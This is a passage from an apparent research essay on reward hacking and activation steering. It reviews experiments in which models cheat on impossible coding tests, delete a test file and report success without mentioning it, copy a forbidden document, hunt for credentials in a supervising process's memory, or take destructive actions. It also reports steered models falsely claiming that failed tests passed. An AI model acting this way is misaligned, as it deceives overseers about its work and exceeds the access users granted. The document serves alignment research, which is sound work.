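Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, takes this composure as evidence that desperation isn't the real cause. Peiris proposes that the model instead represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain and how likely it is that someone is monitoring it. On this account, emotion directions pick up these features because people describe such situations in emotional language, and steering along the directions works because they stand in for the features. In one of Peiris's examples, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate"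 direction rose during its genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. These changes seem to track whether the model has a way forward. But a person who wrongly believed they had found a proof would also feel relieved, so the episode fits both explanations.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross note that fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, and they see no comparable reorganisation in Claude. They conclude that Anthropic found representations of emotional concepts, not functional emotions. Neither their objection nor Peiris's matters much to the dispute about selection, because whatever the direction represents, it rises and falls within a single task and isn't malice. Peiris's objection does affect which direction an experimenter should build next.

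### Stories about work going badly

*Breaking Bad* comes closer to what Peiris has in mind, because its direction comes from descriptions of work that leave out feelings. The researchers chose 50 tasks, some in software (debugging a fault that appears only under load) and some not (tuning an old piano, getting a soufflé to rise). Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, wrote passages about someone partway through a task that was going either well or badly. The researchers told the models not to say how the task was going or mention any emotion, so a reader had to infer its state from events, such as a fix that breaks something else. The direction, called task badness, is the average activation over the bad passages minus the average over the good ones, after the researchers removed the main components of variation in neutral dialogues.

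None of the 1,774 passages contained hacking. A direction built from hacks, like the one from the hack-versus-decline contrast in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, might reduce hacking just by making that kind of text less likely. If subtracting task badness reduces hacking, a better explanation is that the model already associates failure with cheating.

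To validate the direction, the researchers told each model that its fix had failed the test suite for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N until about the tenth failure, then flattened. Increasing M had no comparable effect.

They then compared 48 Qwen runs that cheated on ImpossibleBench with 48 that did not. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' norm (their overall size) over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file. In the other runs it rose by 0.2%. By the end of the cheating runs it had fallen to 0.8%, near its level on a solvable version of the task, while it stayed at 5.6% in runs that kept failing. No particular level triggers a hack, since 73% of the runs that never cheated at some point reached the level at which the others cheated.

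### Steering Qwen in both directions

*Breaking Bad* scales the direction to length one and gives the steering dose α as a fraction of the activations' norm, so at α = −0.25 the subtracted vector is a quarter as long as the activations. The main test used a single coding task from astropy, an astronomy library, on which unsteered Qwen cheated in 97% of runs. Doses of −0.125, −0.25, −0.375 and −0.5 reduced this to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%. The researchers also added the direction on a second astropy task, where doses of +0.125 and +0.25 raised the cheating rate from 41% to 75% and 87%.

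At −0.25, Qwen scored within two points of normal on general benchmarks and still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. In the runs where it cheated, it first edited a test at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering. In the other runs, it kept submitting fixes until it hit the submission limit. Steering may therefore have delayed some of the hacks past the end of the run. Repeating the experiment with a higher limit would show how many.

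The researchers also subtracted other directions at the same dose on the same task.

| Direction subtracted at α = −0.25 | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | no change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task badness, without its emotional part | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Task badness, emotional part only | 33% |

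Subtracting nostalgia reduced cheating by 14 points, although nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. A team that steered against malice and got a cheating rate of 83% could easily report a modest effect of character. Subtracting impossibility or difficulty did little better than subtracting nostalgia, so task badness probably doesn't work merely by encoding how hard the task is. Subtracting task badness also reduced hacking significantly more than subtracting desperation (p < 0.01), but adding either direction had nearly the same effect.

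The last row is surprising because the direction was built from stories without feelings. The researchers had split task badness into the part that 53 emotion directions can account for and the remainder, then scaled each to length one before steering. The emotional part makes up 34% of the original direction's squared length, so its length before scaling was √0.34, or 0.58. Subtracting the whole direction at 0.25 therefore moves the activations only 0.146 along the emotional part, while the test of that part alone moved them the full 0.25. The remainder probably contributes to the 39% too.

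The emotional part, though, has a much larger effect per unit of steering. This is some evidence against Peiris's view that emotions are only a proxy, but it isn't decisive, because the 53 emotion directions may also carry information about the situation.

### Why the 0% is misleading

At α = −0.5, Qwen stopped cheating because it could no longer tell that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after output showing that it had failed. In one reply, it interpreted the letter F, which marks a failed test, as confirming a pass. A model that believes it has passed has no reason to edit the tests, and the benchmark scores this as perfect honesty.

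The problem begins at smaller doses. At −0.25, 99% of the replies after a rejection in runs that didn't hack pointed out the contradictory tests, compared with 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. The 10% cheating rate at −0.375 is therefore also hard to interpret, and the 39% is the largest reduction the experiment can support.

Ordinary checks would probably miss this. At −0.5, Qwen still solved the solvable version of the task in all 20 runs, but on a solvable task, the belief that the tests have passed is usually correct. Its score fell by 5.8 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 3.7 on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Neither drop would show that the model misreads the word "failed". A better check would use tasks where success depends on noticing a failure, and would count false claims of success as well as hacks.

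In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a milder version of the same effect. They built a direction in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for how likely its current approach is to succeed. Steering towards success made the model abandon its approach less often on competition mathematics problems and made it more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out correct. The steered model also wrote code with fewer explanatory comments. A model steered this way might hack less because it is more confident in its first answer.

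### GPT-OSS, Gemma and the CheatBench null

The researchers gave GPT-OSS a programming problem that has an honest solution, along with a forbidden function that returns the answer. Subtracting task badness reduced hacking from 37 of 198 runs (18.7%) to 6 of 150 (4.0%). Adding it had no clear effect, perhaps because task badness was already high whenever the model failed, whether or not it then hacked.

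The controls make the reduction much less convincing. One random direction left hacking at 28 of 150, but another reduced it to 1 of 146. That second direction tripled the length of the model's output and raised honest solutions to 60%, so GPT-OSS hacked less because it worked longer and solved the problem. By the rule the researchers set in advance, the effect was not specific to task badness. Task badness looks better when compared with the two random directions pooled (p = 0.021), but the pooled rate of about 10% isn't close to the rate for either direction.

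Gemma's results on ImpossibleBench are more like Qwen's. Its hacking rate was 42% without steering, 56% at α = +0.06, 31% at −0.06 and 20% at −0.12. Steering along a random direction made no significant difference at either strength tested.

In CheatBench, the second benchmark for Gemma, the agent writes a business document for a client, and a reviewer rejects every version. Each rejection shows the location of a competitor's document, and an episode counts as cheating if the agent opens and copies it. Without steering, Gemma cheated in 35 of 100 episodes. Subtracting task badness at −0.06 gave 32, adding it gave 43, and subtracting desperation gave 37. None of these differences was significant, and steering along a random direction gave 44.

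*Breaking Bad* takes this to mean that task badness has a causal effect only when the model knows it is cheating. The CheatBench instructions don't clearly forbid opening the competitor's document, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it considered this wrong. Pressure also had little time to build, because in most of the cheating runs Gemma opened the document after no more than one rejection.

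The explanation is plausible, but it may not be needed, because steering might have the same effect on both benchmarks. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the three-point fall on CheatBench runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 10. The 11-point fall on ImpossibleBench at the same dose lies inside that interval, and is itself uncertain, with only 44 to 60 runs per arm. The 100 CheatBench episodes also came from 20 tasks repeated five times, so they may contain less information than the formula assumes. The researchers would have learned more by also trying −0.12 on CheatBench, since that dose had the clear effect on ImpossibleBench.

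### How much hacking the natural state could explain

The steering results for Qwen come from two coding tasks and a single layer. Task badness rose by about 2.3% of the norm before a hack and naturally peaks at only about 6.5%, but the researchers subtracted 25%. This pushes the model well past neutral, towards a task that is going extremely well. The fall in Qwen's hacking from 97% to 39% therefore doesn't mean that 58 points of the hacking rate depend on task badness.

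The second astropy task allows a rough estimate of the natural effect. The odds of cheating are p/(1 − p), which is 0.69 at the unsteered rate of 41% and 3.0 at the 75% that followed a dose of +0.125. That dose multiplied the odds by 4.3. If smaller doses work in proportion on a logarithmic scale, the natural rise of 0.023 multiplies them by

4.3^(0.023/0.125) = 1.3

which would take the cheating rate from 41% to about 48%. The assumption fits the first task reasonably well, where each of the first three steps of 0.125 divided the odds by between about six and eight. But it extends the pattern to a dose five times smaller than the smallest of those steps. The researchers also think that steering a single layer understates the state's role. With those reservations, a seven-point effect is real but modest, and most of the hacking on that task would have other causes.

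Jhaveri and colleagues studied the natural effect by producing the state without steering. They rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers seven times, or gave it seven neutral replies, and then gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after the neutral replies and 65% of the time after the rejections. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 points.

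Steering the same model towards desperation did not reproduce this. Misbehaviour fell slightly, from 45% to 41%, and steering with a random direction of the same size lowered it about as much. Jhaveri and colleagues call this weak evidence against a causal role, because their steering was small. Desperation readings taken just before each opportunity did predict misbehaviour, even after adjusting for the number of rejections. If the team had run only the steering test, they would have had a null result for a state that may well matter.

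### A malice direction on the same task

Suppose that Qwen's hacking works roughly as *Breaking Bad* suggests, and that another team subtracts a malice direction on the same tasks. If malice is orthogonal to task badness, the subtraction won't change task badness, and the team should expect a null result, or at most a small, nonspecific fall in hacking like the one from nostalgia. The direction could measure malice perfectly and pass every positive control, yet still be the wrong one for this particular behaviour.

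A slight overlap between the two directions would make the result harder to interpret. If their cosine were 0.1, subtracting malice at 0.25 would also subtract task badness at 0.025. If subtracting task badness lowers the odds of cheating by as much as adding it raised them, cheating on the 41% task would drop to about 34%. The team would need roughly 750 independent runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting this drop. If it did detect the drop, it would wrongly attribute the effect of task badness to malice.

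Choosing the right concept doesn't guarantee finding the right direction. *Breaking Bad* rebuilt the value axis of Jiang and colleagues in Qwen3.6-27B. The value axis and the task-badness direction are both supposed to measure how well things are going, but their cosine was 0.00, and the value axis separated the good stories from the bad ones no better than chance. The way the axis was built may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues used conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule and receives a score of +1 or −1. The rebuilt axis was also less accurate on its own test data than the original. A team that correctly guessed that progress matters could still have steered along a direction unrelated to task badness.

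The likelihood ratio shows how little a malice null can settle once a passing state is among the possibilities. Take three hypotheses, that the hacking runs through malice, through a pressure state, or through neither, and give each a one-third chance. Suppose the malice experiment is excellent, so that the probability of a null is 0.19 if malice is the cause and 0.95 under each of the other two. After a null, the probability of malice is

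0.19 / (0.19 + 0.95 + 0.95) = 0.09

and the other two hypotheses have about 45% each. The experiment has nearly eliminated malice, but it hasn't distinguished a psychological state from a bare habit at all, and more runs would not help.

Such a null would be good evidence against the version of the character account in which models cheat because they are malicious. It would be much weaker evidence for the independence claim, because other traits could still matter, and so could whatever makes a model edit the tests after failing repeatedly. Anthropic also regards the emotion directions as mechanisms the model uses to play the Assistant, which would make desperation part of the persona even though it is temporary.

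The reinforcement claim is compatible with all of this. *Breaking Bad* raises the possibility that if a hack ends a long run of failures and earns reward, reinforcement learning will strengthen the path from pressure to cheating. An emotion-like state would then lead the model to hack because training had selected that route. The experiments used models that had already been trained, so they don't test whether this happened.

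### Is cheating under pressure a trait?

A defender of the character account can reply that a disposition to cheat under pressure is itself a trait. Two students may panic equally in an exam, yet only one copies from a neighbour. On this view, task badness creates the pressure to hack, and character determines how the model responds.

This is partly right. GPT-OSS had equally high task badness in the runs where it hacked and the runs where it failed honestly, while in Qwen a rise in the state helped to separate the two kinds of run. Something lasting in each model must determine how it responds. But all of Qwen's runs used the same parameters, so a lasting trait can only help explain how often Qwen cheated overall, not why it cheated in some runs and not others.

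The reply also risks becoming empty, because we can describe anything a model reliably does in some circumstance as a disposition. If "edits the tests when they keep failing" counts as a trait, the character account is true of every model that does this, including one with only the narrow habit that the account's opponents describe. For the account to have content, the trait must also show up in other behaviour and be measurable without counting hacks. Claude's desperation direction meets that standard as a state, because it affected blackmail as well as code. Rejection had a much narrower effect in Gemma 3. The effect appeared almost entirely in one kind of rule-breaking, and the model became no worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

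Training offers some evidence that the response to pressure is a lasting property that developers can change. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) trained the model to prefer calm replies over frustrated ones, using 280 pairs of replies to impossible puzzles after repeated rejections. Jhaveri and colleagues report that only a small amount of such training removes Gemma's frustration. But a calm tone is a loose measure of an internal state. One reply with a frustration score of zero contains the words "I feel terrible".

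Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 towards a joyful character and then gave it the same histories of rejection as the original model. After these histories, the joyful model broke rules 29 percentage points less often than the original. It also broke them less often after neutral histories, but the reduction was 12.5 points larger after rejections. This is the best evidence for the reply, since changing the model's character made it less sensitive to pressure.

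This result comes from a single training run, and the joyful model caught only 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. Like the over-steered Qwen, it may have reacted less to failure partly because it detected less of it. Training on documents that present failure more positively reduced the effect of rejection further and damaged error correction more. Another training set combined the model's own correct mathematics solutions, narrated in a neutral tone, with exercises in fixing mistakes. It did not target any character, yet it cut rule-breaking by 16 points. That reduction was not specific to rejection, so it doesn't show that the model coped better with pressure, but it shows that rule-breaking can fall substantially for reasons other than a new persona.

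A more direct test would use a direction for composure built from stories about people who stay careful while their work goes badly, again with no hacking in them. The experimenter would steer the model along this direction while holding task badness fixed. If the model then hacked less, composure would be changing what it does under pressure, as the defender claims. If it hacked less only when task badness was allowed to fall, composure would be reducing hacking by preventing the pressure. Either result would count against the independence claim, provided the model still detected when its tests had failed.

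## Claude Mythos Preview and destructive actions

Anthropic's researchers steered a large model along trait directions while it worked as a coding agent, and steering toward traits such as caution made it take fewer destructive actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document released with the model in April, describes the experiment. The researchers steered an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more than the final one. Destructive actions are related to reward hacking but are not the same thing.

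A destructive action here is an operation that is hard or impossible to undo and that the user had not authorised or had ruled out. Examples include overwriting another developer's branch and changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. Some destructive actions are also reward hacks. In one training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoned that removing a file is different from modifying one, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. But overwriting a colleague's branch usually doesn't raise an agent's score, and writing a special case for the test inputs is a reward hack that destroys nothing, so a trait could easily control one kind of misbehaviour and not the other.

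### Restarting the model just before the action

The researchers searched Anthropic's internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for real destructive actions. They cut each transcript off just before the action and had the model continue it repeatedly, with and without steering.

The researchers needed to restart the model at dangerous moments, or do something similar, because destructive actions are rare. In a separate simulated test, the final Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time. By the usual power formula, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 15,600 runs per arm. If restarting the model at a dangerous moment raised the rate to 30%, detecting a halving would take about 120 runs per arm. The restarts also don't simply replay the original run. In a related test on such transcripts, both Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively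 in fewer than half of the continuations.

The drawback is that steering can't change anything before the cut. If a reckless character led the model to choose a risky plan twenty steps earlier, making it cautious at the last step may be too late. A null result from this design would therefore be weak evidence about how character shapes the steps leading to a destructive action. Anyone who uses this design to study reward hacking should also steer some runs from the beginning.

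Anthropic used a large set of emotion directions, trait directions and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many components, called features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as risky code. Steering towards "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model reason in writing more often before acting, and reduced destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the same two effects. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" reduced this reasoning and increased destructive actions.

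That last result seems at odds with the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hacked less when researchers added the "calm" direction. Anthropic suspects a parallel with people, who ruminate more and feel less agency in negative moods, and so stop and think. The two tasks also differ. Calm may have relieved the pressure that led Sonnet 4.5 to cheat, but a destructive command may need only a moment's carelessness, which calm would not prevent. Whatever the explanation, a direction's effect on one kind of misbehaviour does not reliably predict its effect on another.

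The researchers measured each effect as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This is sensible because general damage from steering tends to affect both signs and cancel out. It doesn't fully replace a comparison with random directions, which the card reports for a different steering experiment but not for this one. The researchers also picked these groups after testing many candidates, so any one direction may have been selected partly by luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation when a whole group of related directions has the same effect.

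They also looked at transcripts without steering. Positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than in the comparison cases, and negative emotions and the rigour-related traits were less active. In the comparison cases, however, the model was about to think and then behave harmlessly. The difference might therefore reflect whether the model was about to think rather than whether it was about to do harm. Harmless commands issued without thinking would have made a cleaner comparison.

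### How caution can work without changing the model's goals

Trait steering can reduce destructive actions just by making the model think more often. Suppose it thinks first in 30% of continuations and acts destructively in 10% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. Its overall rate is

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.31

Now suppose that steering towards caution raises the share with thinking to 70% and changes nothing else:

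0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.19

In a hypothetical example, steering makes a model deliberate more often and destructive actions fall by 12 percentage points, but their rate is unchanged both when the model deliberates and when it doesn't. The model's goals and its concern for the user's files may be the same as before. Anthropic does report that deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently by making their risks more salient, and that the directions that mattered most were those that promoted or suppressed deliberation.

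To test whether caution works only through deliberation, an experimenter could make the model think before every action in both arms and steer towards caution in only one. In the invented example, the rate would then be 10% in each arm, and caution would appear to do nothing. If caution still reduced the rate, it would also be working in another way, perhaps by changing how the model weighs a risk it has already noticed. Sorting the existing runs by whether the model thought isn't enough, because the model may be more inclined to think in situations where it was unlikely to do damage anyway.

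A defender of the character account can reasonably say that caution mostly means stopping to think. If so, the trait worked in its ordinary way, and explaining how it worked doesn't make the effect less real. For destructive actions in this version of the model, the equivalent of the independence claim looks false.

It is much less clear that the same route would reduce reward hacking. The agent that reversed a test in scikit-learn had already found the fault, and Mythos Preview considered the merits of deleting the test file before deleting it. More thinking could even help a model find a hack it would otherwise have missed. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described steered runs in which the model identified a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway in its final response. That steering targeted the model's awareness of being tested and degraded its output,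 so the comparison is loose, but the runs show that a model can notice a problem and not act on it.

Suppose a team steers a coding model towards caution on ImpossibleBench and its cheating doesn't change. If the model already reasons before every command, steering had no room to increase deliberation. If the model did deliberate more, the result is more interesting, because steering clearly changed its behaviour without reducing its cheating. The team can only tell these cases apart if it records how often and how long the model thinks. That record would also serve as a positive control, since caution should increase deliberation.

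### When both signs of steering suppress the behaviour

A user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the environment lacked the credentials for signing. When the model said so, the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the process supervising it. During the search, a feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired repeatedly and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

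The researchers steered along this feature in both directions. Subtracting it reduced the credential hunting, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding it also strongly reduced the hunting, because the model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at steering strengths well below those that produce incoherent text.

Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations. On this view, a small addition can bring the action to mind, while a larger one can trigger something like guilt and lead to refusal. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour before stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic also cites as evidence that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature all combine negative feeling with high arousal. But even the closest three, "hateful", "disgusted" and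 "enraged", have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so the overlap is small and the refusals are better evidence.

A response that rises and then falls as the dose increases can easily produce a false null. For example, a direction in a coding model might have the following effects, with the dose given as a fraction of the activations' norm.

| Dose | Hacks | Refuses | Works by ordinary means |
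|---|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| −0.06 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| −0.03 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| +0.03 | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| +0.06 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| +0.09 | 25% | 60% | 15% |

A team that tests only +0.06 gets a hack rate of 40%, the same as the unsteered rate, and finds no effect. A team that averages the three positive doses also gets 40%. A third team compares +0.09 with −0.09, gets 25% for both and reports no difference, although each dose lowered the hack rate by 15 percentage points. All three teams would be wrong to conclude that steering has no effect, and more runs would only make them more confident in that conclusion.

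Testing for a trend can also miss a real effect. The rank correlation between dose and hack rate across all seven rows is 0.29, which could easily occur by chance if the direction had no effect. A rank correlation can detect an effect that keeps rising or keeps falling as the dose increases, but it mostly misses one that reverses partway.

The third team's mistake is relevant to the panel of emotions and traits, because Anthropic summarised those results as positive minus negative steering. A direction that suppressed destructive actions when steered either positively or negatively could have scored near zero on that measure, so the directions that failed may still affect these actions. This doesn't cast doubt on the groups that passed, because their effects do depend on the sign.

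A refusal column would have kept all three teams from misreading their results. At +0.06 the hack rate hasn't changed, but refusals have risen from 0% to 30%, which is easy to see in 100 runs. Counting hacks, refusals and honest attempts separately takes almost no extra work, and it is hard to see a good reason not to do it. A team should also test several positive and negative doses, including some small enough to resemble the direction's natural variation.

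A malice direction might behave the same way. Adding it could make the model recognise its own plan as malicious and refuse, which would reduce hacking. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that malice had nothing to do with hacking. Subtracting the direction could remove both the temptation to hack and the recognition that hacking is malicious. If losing the temptation lowered the hacking rate by ten points and losing the recognition raised it by ten, the rate would not change, even though malice was affecting the model's behaviour in two ways.

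### Task cheating rose during post-training

Another finding in the same card bears more directly on the selection argument. The researchers took transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved and again cut them off just before the bad action. They then had both the post-trained model and the base model, which had only been through pre-training, continue the transcripts. "Task cheating" (their label for reward hacking) and "overeagerness" increased most over post-training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly.

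The transcripts all come from moments when the post-trained model went wrong, which biases the comparison towards showing an increase in misbehaviour. The base model also had to continue text that another model had written, and some of its misbehaviour may reflect hints of trouble in that text. Anthropic adds that a base model's natural behaviour as a coding agent is hard to define. These problems make the size of each change doubtful, but they don't readily explain why cheating rose while destructive actions fell, since the transcripts for both were selected in the same way.

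Despite the rise, the final Mythos Preview model hacked less often than all of Anthropic's earlier models on a separate set of impossible coding tasks, whether or not the instructions discouraged hacking. A developer can reduce hacking from one model to the next even if each model's post-training still increases it.

The researchers then looked for features that could account for the changes and mostly failed. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so an increase or decrease in a feature's activation didn't translate simply into a change in behaviour. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activation had shifted. They had more success searching the training data for key phrases or commands from a bad behaviour, and in some cases found data that had specifically reinforced it. They suggest that at least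 some of the effects may be best understood through data that reinforced closely related behaviours, rather than through general internal mechanisms.

These results fit the selection argument. Cheating and overeagerness help a model finish tasks and so can earn reward, while deleting a user's files seldom does. The behaviours that rose are therefore the ones training was most likely to strengthen, whereas a single "bad character" would presumably have made all four rise together. In some cases the researchers could point to the training data behind the behaviour. This is good evidence for the reinforcement claim, although that claim was already well supported. It also gives the independence claim some support, because a habit learned from specific examples need not involve character.

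The character account can explain the same pattern if post-training produced an eager, hard-working Assistant. Eagerness would explain the cheating and the overeager changes. On matched transcripts, rigour-related trait directions were more active in the post-trained model than in the base model, which might explain why destructive actions fell. Emotion directions were mostly similar in the two models. This explanation is also a little convenient, since one can usually invent a character to fit a list of behaviours after seeing it. It would be more convincing if steering against eagerness reduced cheating in the post-trained model.

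The comparison also covers post-training as a whole, which can include imitation of example answers as well as reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of the rise came from reward. The text search favours narrow explanations, because searching for a particular command can find training episodes that contain it but would miss any effect from many unrelated episodes that each made the model slightly more eager.

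Finding the responsible data doesn't rule out character as an explanation either, because training on particular examples can change a model's character. In one episode, a bug left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired while the model considered this plan. Anthropic worries that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. If that happened, the specific data would have affected later behavior by changing the model's character.

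### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

If character (or anything else inside the model) carried the effect of post-training on cheating, would this search have found it? Probably not reliably. Suppose that a feature's contribution to cheating is its activation a multiplied by its effect per unit w. When training changes both, the contribution changes by

Δ(aw) = w·Δa + a·Δw + Δa·Δw

A search for features whose activation has shifted detects Δa. But the researchers found that features' effects often changed during post-training, so Δw is important too. Suppose a feature fires when tests keep failing, with an activation of 2 both before and after training, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the log-odds of cheating before training and 0.6 after. Although the activation is unchanged, the feature's contribution grows from 0.2 to 1.2, which multiplies the odds of cheating by 2.7 and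 would raise a cheating rate of 20% to about 40%.

The cause might also be spread over hundreds of features that each moved slightly, or lie in a layer the researchers didn't examine. They trained their sparse autoencoder on one middle layer of one snapshot from post-training. Even in that layer, the autoencoder may not have learned the relevant feature. In the episode with the deleted test file, another tool, which translates activations into short descriptions, repeatedly produced phrases about how a grader would judge the deletion, but the autoencoder showed nothing specific to graders. Such descriptions can be inaccurate, but these appeared on about 10% of the tokens, so Anthropic was inclined to trust them and suspected a limitation of the autoencoder.

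Claude Mythos 5, the June successor, provides a better example of a cause that the autoencoder missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that sparse autoencoders again failed to measure awareness of graders. Verbal descriptions detected it in certain coding environments, and directions built from contrasting prompts supported the finding. When the researchers steered against this awareness, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, so the awareness did affect rewarded behaviour. The effects were mostly on presentation, with no comparable change in how the model solved the tasks, and the researchers tested a version that differed from the final Mythos 5.

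An unsuccessful search of this kind was likely to fail whether or not a mediator existed, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The successful text searches are more informative because they at least identify a plausible cause.

### Steering in later system cards

The analyses of model internals in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 don't repeat the experiment with caution and destructive actions. For Opus 4.8, the researchers steered against awareness of being tested, at a dose of 0.10 times the average activation norm. An early version of Mythos Preview had tolerated about that dose with negligible damage, but it measurably degraded Opus 4.8's output, so a dose that is safe in one model can't be assumed safe in another. Control directions, built from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving, also increased misaligned behaviour, though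 by less than steering against test awareness did. One control direction damaged the output so badly that Anthropic left it out of the quality comparison.

Repeating the experiment on a newer model would probably still require transcripts cut off at a dangerous moment. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal.

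In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic proposes steering a model towards awareness of graders and checking whether it reward hacks more. This would directly test whether such awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its success criteria. Steering against the awareness had shown no egregious increase in misbehaviour, but Anthropic says that result provides no direct evidence on this question. The experimenter should try several steering strengths and count refusals separately, because a model that strongly represents a grader may exploit it at one strength and become very careful at another.

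## Suppressing hacks with directions built from hacks

The surest way to steer a model away from reward hacking is probably to build the steering direction from hacks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and almost eliminated its hacking on ImpossibleBench. The result is useful for reducing hacking, but much less useful for finding out whether character causes it.

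### Committing to a hack and declining one

Meek and colleagues began with 103 transcripts of Qwen working on tasks with conflicting tests. Qwen had hacked in 42 of them. Another language model, GLM-5, read the transcripts roughly a sentence at a time and marked segments where Qwen was hacking, for example by planning a special case for one input. It also marked segments where Qwen declined to hack, either by rejecting the idea as cheating or by accepting that an honest solution would fail. The team built its direction from 24 of the hacked transcripts. For the hack segments, it computed

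v_hack = average over transcripts of [mean(h over hack segments) − mean(h over the other reasoning)]

and it did the same with the declining segments to get v_decline. After scaling both to length one, the hack direction u is v_hack − v_decline, again scaled to length one.

The two directions overlap considerably (cosine 0.35), apparently because hacking and declining both tend to occur when the model is about to stop reasoning and act. Subtracting v_decline removes this shared part.

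In the contrast used to build u, declining to hack usually means submitting a solution that fails, so u points slightly away from finishing (its cosine with a separate direction for being about to act is −0.24). Subtracting u therefore makes Qwen slightly more likely to submit, and some of the drop in hacking may come from it submitting an honest but failed attempt before it finds a hack. Meek and colleagues computed the part of u that is free of this overlap but used it only for analysis. Steering with it would show how much the overlap contributes to the drop.

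They also optimised a direction. Starting from a random vector, they adjusted it until the model became less likely to write 108 sentences that committed to a hack and more likely to write replacements, such as a statement that it should not cheat but submit honestly.

### Addition and capping

The team steered at a single layer, on every token of the model's reasoning. Addition is the basic steering rule, h' = h + s·u, which moves every activation by the same amount. A cap changes only the activations that extend too far along the direction. If u·h is the projection (how far h extends along u) and τ is the chosen limit, then

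h' = h − max(0, u·h − τ)·u

With τ = −8, capping leaves a token with a projection of −10 unchanged and moves a token at −3 to −8. Addition with s = −4 would move them to −14 and −7. Capping suits this behaviour because the projection tends to spike before a hack. Its maximum over the last stretch of reasoning predicted a hacking edit better than its average did.

A floor is the opposite of a cap and raises any projection below τ to τ. The team applied floors to a third direction, built from reasoning that cites the specification, a written set of principles against reward hacking.

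Each setting had 60 runs, two on each of 30 test tasks. Qwen also attempted the original versions of these tasks, which had sound tests, as a check on its ability. Brackets give 90% intervals.

| Intervention | Hacks, impossible tasks | Honest submissions, impossible tasks | Solved, original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% (18–37) | 60% (49–70) | 75% (65–83) |
| Hack direction, cap at 0 | 10% (5–18) | 67% (56–76) | 75% (65–83) |
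| Hack direction, cap at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% (61–80) | 77% (67–84) |
| Hack direction, addition at −4 | 2% (0–7) | 88% (80–94) | 70% (60–79) |
| Optimised direction, addition at 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% (84–96) | 82% (72–88) |
| Specification in the prompt | 2% (0–7) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |
| Specification direction, floor at 10 | 20% (13–30) | 62% (51–71) | 78% (68–86) |
| Specification direction, addition at 16 | 3% (1–10) | 83% (74–90) | 68% (58–77) |

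The fall in hacking is unlikely to be due to chance. All 15 settings that used the hack direction or an optimised one reduced the rate to 10% or less, and caps tighter than −8 reduced it to zero. The rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% could be due to chance, since it amounts to four runs out of 60 and the neighbouring strengths gave 77% and 72%.

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat two runs of the same task as independent. The results also include no random direction for comparison. This matters because one random direction nearly eliminated hacking in GPT-OSS. However, Qwen's steady solve rate makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

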